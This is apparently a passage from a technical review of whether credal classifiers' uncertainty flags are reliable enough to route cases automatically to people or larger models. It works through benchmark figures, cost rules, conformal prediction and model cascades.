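The nearest thing to an outside test is by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package that runs many uncertainty methods on the same benchmarks. It is not fully independent, because co-author Timo Löhr also helped devise CreRL, one of the credal methods compared. They trained a standard image network, ResNet50, on the large ImageNet dataset and measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve over three runs. They ranked predictions by total uncertainty where a method defined it, not by the epistemic part alone.

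A single network with no added uncertainty method was highly competitive. The methods that beat it included both credal methods and methods that use a distribution over predictions. Hofman and colleagues conclude that the kind of representation matters less here than how one builds the underlying ensemble. Posterior networks, on which CDEC and IDEC are based, were consistently worse than the single network. The baseline in Caprio and colleagues' experiments may therefore have been easy to beat, although those experiments used different images.

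Epistemic uncertainty was more useful on images unlike the training data. On those images, the single network was clearly worse than CreRL and deep ensembles, and the best methods again included both kinds of representation.

The Ghent experiments gave similar results on small tabular datasets, and Detavernier and De Bock had no stake in the epistemic score. In the standard setting, the epistemic score from ten models was on average 1.3 points worse than the classifier's own probability for naive Bayes, but 3.9 points better for generative forests. Naive Bayes with tuned smoothing already ranks its predictions fairly well, and an epistemic score alone misses errors caused by overlapping classes. A generative forest's confidence is often misplaced, and disagreement among ten forests reveals many of the errors a single forest makes with near certainty.

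## Is the flag reliable enough to send cases to people automatically?

The flag is probably not reliable enough on its own. On benchmark data, passing flagged instances to a competent person would raise accuracy by several points for a modest amount of work. But naive Bayes would still misclassify about 4% of the instances it kept in one data set and 23% in another. A larger gap in the evidence is that none of the studies covered here gave flagged instances to people and measured how well they did, although such an experiment may exist.

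### What deferral has to achieve

If a hospital passes flagged cases to doctors automatically, nobody checks the rest. The classifier therefore has to make few errors on the cases that aren't flagged. The doctors need enough time for the flagged cases, and they have to do better on them than the classifier would. These conditions must also hold when the patients, the equipment or the way staff fill in records changes.

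A large accuracy gap between flagged and unflagged instances shows that the classifier does badly on the cases it would pass on. It doesn't show whether its errors on the other cases are tolerable, how many cases the doctors would receive, or whether the doctors would do any better.

The gain in accuracy depends on three numbers. If the classifier passes on a share f of all cases, and it would have been right on a proportion a of those while the person is right on a proportion h, accuracy rises by

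f × (h − a)

Suppose that people are right 95% of the time, whichever cases they receive. In Corani and Zaffalon's 2008 results, the version of the credal classifier that assumes values are missing at random (MAR) flagged 10.7% of the instances in the segment data set, and naive Bayes was right on 52.5% of those. Sending these instances to people would raise overall accuracy from 91.0% to about 95.5%. Out of every 1,000 instances, people would receive 107 and get about five wrong, while naive Bayes would get about 39 of the other 893 wrong.

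On letter, the credal classifier flagged 8.4% of the instances, and naive Bayes was right on only 22% of them. Sending these to people gives a larger gain, about 6.1 points, but a much worse final accuracy, about 78.5%, up from 72.4%. Naive Bayes misclassifies 23% of the letters it keeps, so accuracy could not exceed 78.9% even if people made no mistakes. To reach 90%, the user would have to send people another 64% of all letters, chosen at random from the unflagged ones.

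### When is it worth asking?

People's time also has a cost. Say that an error costs 1 and asking a person costs c, so that with c = 0.2 avoiding one error is worth five consultations. The expected loss is 1 − a if the classifier answers and 1 − h + c if the person does. Deferral is therefore better when

h − a > c

that is, when the person's accuracy on the cases exceeds the classifier's by more than the cost of asking. For a person who is never wrong, this is Chow's rule.

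The same rule applies to unflagged instances. On the letter dataset, people who are right 95% of the time would beat naive Bayes by 18 points on the unflagged instances. If asking a person is less than 0.18 times as bad as a wrong answer, the user should therefore pass on every letter and ignore the flag. If it is more than 0.73 times as bad, the user should pass on none. The flag is useful between these limits. On the segment dataset, naive Bayes is right on 95.6% of the unflagged instances, slightly more often than the people, so the user should never pass those on.

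| Data set | Share passed on | Accuracy without people | Accuracy with people | Errors among kept instances | Cost of asking at which only flagged instances are worth passing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| segment | 10.7% | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.4% | below 0.43 |
| letter | 8.4% | 72.4% | 78.5% | 23.0% | 0.18 to 0.73 |
| glass | 47.9% | 67.5% | 87.4% | 19.6% | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| waveform | 1.0% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 18.4% | 0.13 to 0.45 |

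With a large sample, as in Waveform, the flagged instances are hard and worth passing to a person, but so few that deferring them hardly changes overall performance.

Some flagged instances are not worth sending to people. When the credal classifier allows for every possible missing value, it flags practically every instance in the splice data set, and naive Bayes is right on 95% of them. People who are also right 95% of the time would not improve accuracy, and they would have to look at nearly the whole data set.

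### Does a short list of classes help?

Unlike a plain rejection, a credal classifier gives the person a list of the classes it has not ruled out. Corani and colleagues describe a factory that sorts surface defects to decide how to repair them. If the classifier returns two kinds of defect, the factory can use a machine that repairs either kind, and it needs a person only if no such machine exists.

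The list helps only if it contains the true class. In the 2008 experiment, it contained the true class for 96.7% of the flagged instances in segment but only 57.7% in letter. A person who had to choose from the list could therefore be right on at most 57.7% of the flagged letters, and the gain would be at most 3.0 points instead of 6.1. Among the ten data sets with more than two classes, the list contained the true class more than 95% of the time only in segment, splice and waveform, and the last two have just three classes.

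Letting the person answer outside the list removes this ceiling, but the person then has to consider all 26 letters again, so the list saves less work. A list without the right letter may also mislead someone who trusts it.

Lists can also be too long to be useful; on segment, they held 3.7 of the seven classes on average. Imoussaten and Montmain propose a way to shorten them in *Interval Criterion-Based Evidential Set-Valued Classification*. They work with belief functions, an extension of probability in which evidence can support a group of classes without being divided among them. The usual cautious rule drops a class only if its highest possible probability is below another class's lowest. Their version compares that highest probability with a single estimate for the other class, made by splitting the undivided evidence equally.

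For example, suppose that 45% of the evidence points to a dress, 20% to a shirt and 35% to one or the other. The probability of a dress is then between 45% and 80%, and that of a shirt between 20% and 55%, so the cautious rule returns both. The single estimate for a dress is 62.5%, which exceeds 55%, so the new rule returns only the dress. Imoussaten and Montmain prove that the new rule never returns a class that the cautious rule drops. They report good results on images of clothing, using measures that balance caution against precision. In a system that defers automatically, however, a shorter list can mean that nobody looks at the case. In this example, nobody would check the image, even though the probability of a shirt could be as high as 55%.

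### How many cases would people receive?

One argument for the flag is that it needs no threshold. Corani and colleagues point out that naive Bayes gives the texture it chooses a probability above 95% for most images, so a rule that sends people every image below an ordinary threshold would send very few. The credal classifier flags about 2% of the images even among those above 95%. But even with inflated probabilities, a user could set the threshold at 99.9% or send people the 5% of images with the lowest probabilities.

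The user of a credal classifier also influences how many cases are flagged, but without seeing the effect in advance. The number depends on the prior's weight s, the amount of training data and the treatment of missing values. In the texture experiment, the share of images flagged fell from 79% with 50 training images to about 5% with all 4,500. A factory that started with few images would have to inspect most of its surfaces by hand at first. That may well be right, but the factory could not plan its staffing from the flag alone.

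Corani and Zaffalon's tests with more missing data show how quickly the workload can grow. They ran the conservative version on the segment dataset, deleting 5% or 15% of the values in the affected half of each feature's range. They then repeated both tests with only six of the 19 features. The last column of the table again assumes that people are right 95% of the time.

| Features | Values deleted | Share passed on | Naive Bayes, all instances | Naive Bayes, flagged | Accuracy with people |
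|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 45% | 91.6% | 84.1% | 96.5% |
| 19 | 15% | 82% | 91.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| 6 | 5% | 22% | 93.8% | 79.1% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 15% | 51% | 93.0% | 87.7% | 97.0% |

With all 19 features, the extra deletions nearly doubled the workload, even though naive Bayes was as accurate as before. Removing 13 features sharply cut the workload and improved the final accuracy, since naive Bayes does better without redundant features.

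Under the lighter deletions, the MAR version would have sent only 10.5% of the instances to people, who would have raised accuracy to 95.8%. The conservative version sends them another 35% of the instances and raises accuracy by a further 0.7 percentage points. That is about one error avoided for every 50 extra consultations, so the extra consultations are worthwhile only if an error is more than about 50 times as bad as a consultation. That could be true where errors are very serious, as in some medical decisions.

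A graded score, such as a robustness value, fits a fixed workload better than the flag. Detavernier and De Bock describe using such a score to automate the most reliable predictions and to select the least reliable ones for classification by hand. A clinic that sees 200 patients a day but has time to review only 20 can choose the 20 with the lowest robustness values. The flag might pick out five patients or 60, and it would not rank them.

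However, fixing the number of cases that people review doesn't guarantee a particular accuracy on the rest. In Detavernier and De Bock's separate experiments with several kinds of neighbourhood, naive Bayes was about 82% accurate on the predictions that remained after removing the least trusted 10%, whichever score they used. At that rate, a clinic that classified the remaining 180 patients automatically would make about 32 errors a day.

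### What happens when the data change?

A user would normally decide whether to trust automatic deferral by testing the classifier on labelled data. These tests can be badly misleading, as Corani and Zaffalon showed with voting records altered to have blanks in different groups of members in the training and test data. The table compares the cross-validation estimates from the training data with the results on the test data.

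| | Share passed on, predicted | Share passed on, actual | Errors among kept members, predicted | Errors among kept members, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAR version | 10% | 0% | 6% | 29% |
| Every missing value allowed | 50% | 45% | 0% | 1% |

The MAR version sent no members to a person and got more than a quarter of them wrong. Based on this evidence, someone approving it would have expected it to send one member in ten to a person and make few errors on the rest. The conservative version behaved almost as predicted, but it sent nearly half the members to a person.

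The fall in the share of flagged cases from 10% to zero could have served as a warning. Users can track this share without knowing the true classes, and a sudden change is a sign that the data are different. But the share may stay the same when familiar feature values start to occur with a different class, so it is not a dependable warning.

Automatic deferral is safest if the model's assumptions hold. On the simulated display that Mattei and colleagues used, adding noise produced more flags, and the unflagged predictions stayed accurate. But on the noisiest textures, naive Bayes was right on only 28% of the images it did not flag. Even if people had classified 95% of the flagged images correctly, overall accuracy would have been about 43%.

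### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction also returns several classes for some instances, but unlike credal classifiers, it guarantees how often the returned sets contain the true class. If the user chooses a level of 95%, the sets contain the true class at least 95% of the time on average. The method works with any classifier. The user holds back some labelled cases and scores each by how badly the classifier's output fits the true class, for example as one minus the probability the classifier gives that class. With 99 held-back cases and a 95% level, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. For a new case, the method returns every class whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

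If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the true class. This guarantee doesn't depend on assumptions about priors or independent features. It still holds if the model is poor, but the sets are larger.

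A credal classifier has no preset coverage level. Across flagged and unflagged instances, its predictions contained the true class 95.7% of the time on the segment data set but only 75.4% on letter. A conformal method built on naive Bayes would reach 95% on letter too, but it would give people more work. Naive Bayes's top choice is correct for 72.4% of the letters, so at least another 22.6% would need a set of two or more letters to reach 95%. The credal classifier returned such sets for 8.4%.

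The conformal guarantee limits how often the sets miss the true class across all cases, but automatic deferral needs a low error rate among the cases the classifier keeps. If the permitted miss rate is 5% and the method returns a single class for 60% of cases, all the misses could fall among those, and up to 5/60 of them, or about 8%, could be wrong. In general, the error rate among the kept cases can be as high as the permitted miss rate divided by the share kept. The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold even when coverage is poor for a small group. A method that covers 98% of patients with a common disease and 68% of those with a rare one still reaches 95% overall if the rare disease makes up a tenth of the patients.

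Like cross-validation, conformal prediction relies on new cases resembling the old ones. Its guarantee would not have applied to the altered voting records, because the blanks fell in a different group among the test members than among the members available for setting the cut-off.

A user can also estimate an upper limit on a credal classifier's error rate by testing it on labelled cases held back from training. If it makes no errors on 300 unflagged cases, its error rate on such cases is below 1% with 95% confidence. If it makes none on 60, the upper limit is about 5%. The test leaves fewer labelled cases for training, and credal classifiers flag the most cases when labelled data is scarce.

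The two methods could be combined, since conformal prediction can use any score. If the score is one minus the naive Bayes probability, conformal prediction treats instances A and B from the opening section alike, because both have a probability of 68%. The score could instead be how far a credal set must grow before a class becomes possible. The local robustness values of A and B are 3.3% and 10.8%, so a cut-off of 5% would return both classes for A and one for B. The prediction sets would keep their guarantee and would also reflect how little data supports the prediction for A. None of the studies covered here tried this.

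### Sending hard cases to another model

Cases can also be deferred to another model instead of a person. In a cascade, a small model answers the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a larger one. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, a 2026 paper, gives the Viola-Jones face detector as a classic example, which uses a series of increasingly complex classifiers to discard the parts of an image that contain no face. Most recent cascades route by confidence, keeping the small model's answer if its top probability exceeds a threshold.

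In *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness*, Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos (2018) built a cascade that routes cases by a credal measure instead. A sum-product network calculates probabilities through layers of additions and multiplications. Its simplest version for classification is equivalent to naive Bayes. To learn a larger network, their program repeatedly divides the training data, grouping similar cases at the addition nodes and separating unrelated features at the multiplication nodes. Each weight at an addition node is the share of cases in one group, so weights deep in the network may be based on very few cases.

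They calculate each prediction's robustness value by applying ε-contamination to all these weights. If the value is below a threshold, the next network takes over, and the last one has to answer. (Their printed definition of robustness requires only that no other class dominates the predicted one. That would make every prediction robust, because the original weights are always in the credal set. They must mean that the predicted class dominates all the others.)

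Conaty and colleagues suggest that an expert could set the threshold at 0.01 to accept most predictions or at 0.5 to accept only very certain ones. They also set it automatically to the value that gives the highest accuracy on the training data. They report that the cascade improved accuracy on UCI data sets with little extra effort. This is direct evidence that a graded credal flag can route cases usefully.

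Choosing the threshold in this way may overfit, although they argue that it does not, because the program learns only when to defer. Suppose the first network is right on 85% of both the training data and new data. A larger second network has nearly memorised the training data, so it is right on 99% of it but on only 84% of new data. The threshold that works best on the training data then passes almost every case to the second network, which is slightly worse on new data. Choosing the threshold on held-back cases would avoid this.

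The second model only has to be more accurate than the first on the cases it receives. If the first model abstains on 20% of cases and would have been right on 55% of those, a second model that is right on 70% of them raises overall accuracy by three percentage points, even if it is worse on all the other cases. The same condition applies when the cases go to people.

Three of the same researchers later contributed to *Robustness in Sum-Product Networks with Continuous and Categorical Data* (de Wit, de Campos and colleagues, 2019), which extended the robustness measure to continuous features. The paper tested it on online purchases, some of them fraudulent, where deferring to staff would be natural. It reports that the measure separated easy from hard instances better than the probability of the most probable class did. This result concerns the model's own errors, so it doesn't show that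 staff would judge the hard purchases better.

Routing cases by confidence takes no account of the errors that the next model makes, and credal flags share this weakness. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) notes that routing by confidence often works remarkably well anyway. The paper derives the best possible rule and shows that confidence alone can fall short when the next model is a specialist that is good at only some cases, when labels are noisy, or when the test data differ from the training data. In these settings, the paper's rules, which were added after training, did significantly better.

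A credal flag also comes from the first model alone, so if a hospital passes flagged cases to a heart specialist, the flag does not distinguish a doubtful heart case from a doubtful skin case. The robustness experiments suggest that credal classifiers have some advantage when training data are scarce or noisy, but these classifiers do not help judge whether the specialist will do better. The 2026 paper describes the reliability of confidence-based cascades under distribution shift as largely unexplored.

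### Choosing the right person

Learning to defer is meant to take the person into account. The usual approach trains a deferral rule on cases that both the classifier and the person have answered, so that the rule can pick out cases where the person does better. This requires many answers from each person, and new ones when the staff change.

*No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) uses conformal sets to avoid that training. For each new case, it scores each expert by how often they were right on past cases where both the true class and the expert's answer were in the new case's set. It then sends the case to the expert with the highest score.

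For example, one neurologist might be right on 90% of all patients but on only 60% of those with a choice between Alzheimer's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies. A colleague might be right on 80% of all patients but on 75% of that group. A patient whose set contains those two diseases should go to the colleague, but a rule based on overall accuracy would choose the first neurologist.

The scores are uncertain because the records are usually small. If an expert has judged 100 cases spread evenly over ten classes, only about 20 belong to any pair of classes. An accuracy of 75% measured on 20 cases has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the records could easily rank the two neurologists in the wrong order. The paper acknowledges that the estimates are coarse and ties are frequent, and suggests breaking them by overall accuracy or cost.

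A system could also use the classes that a credal classifier returns to choose an expert for each case. But on a data set like letter, where the returned set often lacks the true class, it would often choose an expert suited to telling apart the wrong classes.

### Are the same cases hard for people?

None of the studies covered here tested people on credally flagged cases or compared people who received a credal set with people who did not. The assumption that people are right on 95% of flagged cases is untested, and the gain depends heavily on it. If they were right on only 75%, the gain on segment would fall from 4.5 points to 2.4, and at 55% it would almost vanish. The gain on letter is less sensitive, and would still be 2.8 points at 55%, because naive Bayes does so badly on the flagged cases there.

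Whether people find these cases hard probably depends on why the classifier does. A person looking at the simulated display, where a 7 can look exactly like a 1, has the same information as the classifier and can't do better, but an engineer who can read the control unit's signal will know the digit immediately. Similarly, a person who sees the original image of a letter has far more information than someone who sees only the measurements that naive Bayes uses.

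Scarce training data may handicap people less than it handicaps a classifier. A doctor may have treated many patients with a symptom that occurred only once in the training set. Credal flags reflect scarcity better than they reflect overlapping classes, whereas a probability near one half often means that the recorded features can't settle the case for anyone. People might therefore help more on flagged cases than on cases selected by a probability threshold. This possible advantage is a reason to prefer the flag, but accuracy-rejection curves can't detect it because they measure only the classifier's errors. It remains a conjecture until someone measures people's accuracy on both groups.

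There is little evidence about professionals, and it is less encouraging. In Kern and colleagues' study of cancer patients, the care team predicted the place of death about as well as naive Bayes did. If that were also true of flagged patients, sending their cases to the team would add work without improving the predictions. But a care team can obtain information that the classifier lacks. The patient's own preference was often missing from the data, and a flag that prompted a doctor to ask about it could improve the prediction even if the doctor's judgement were no better than the classifier's.
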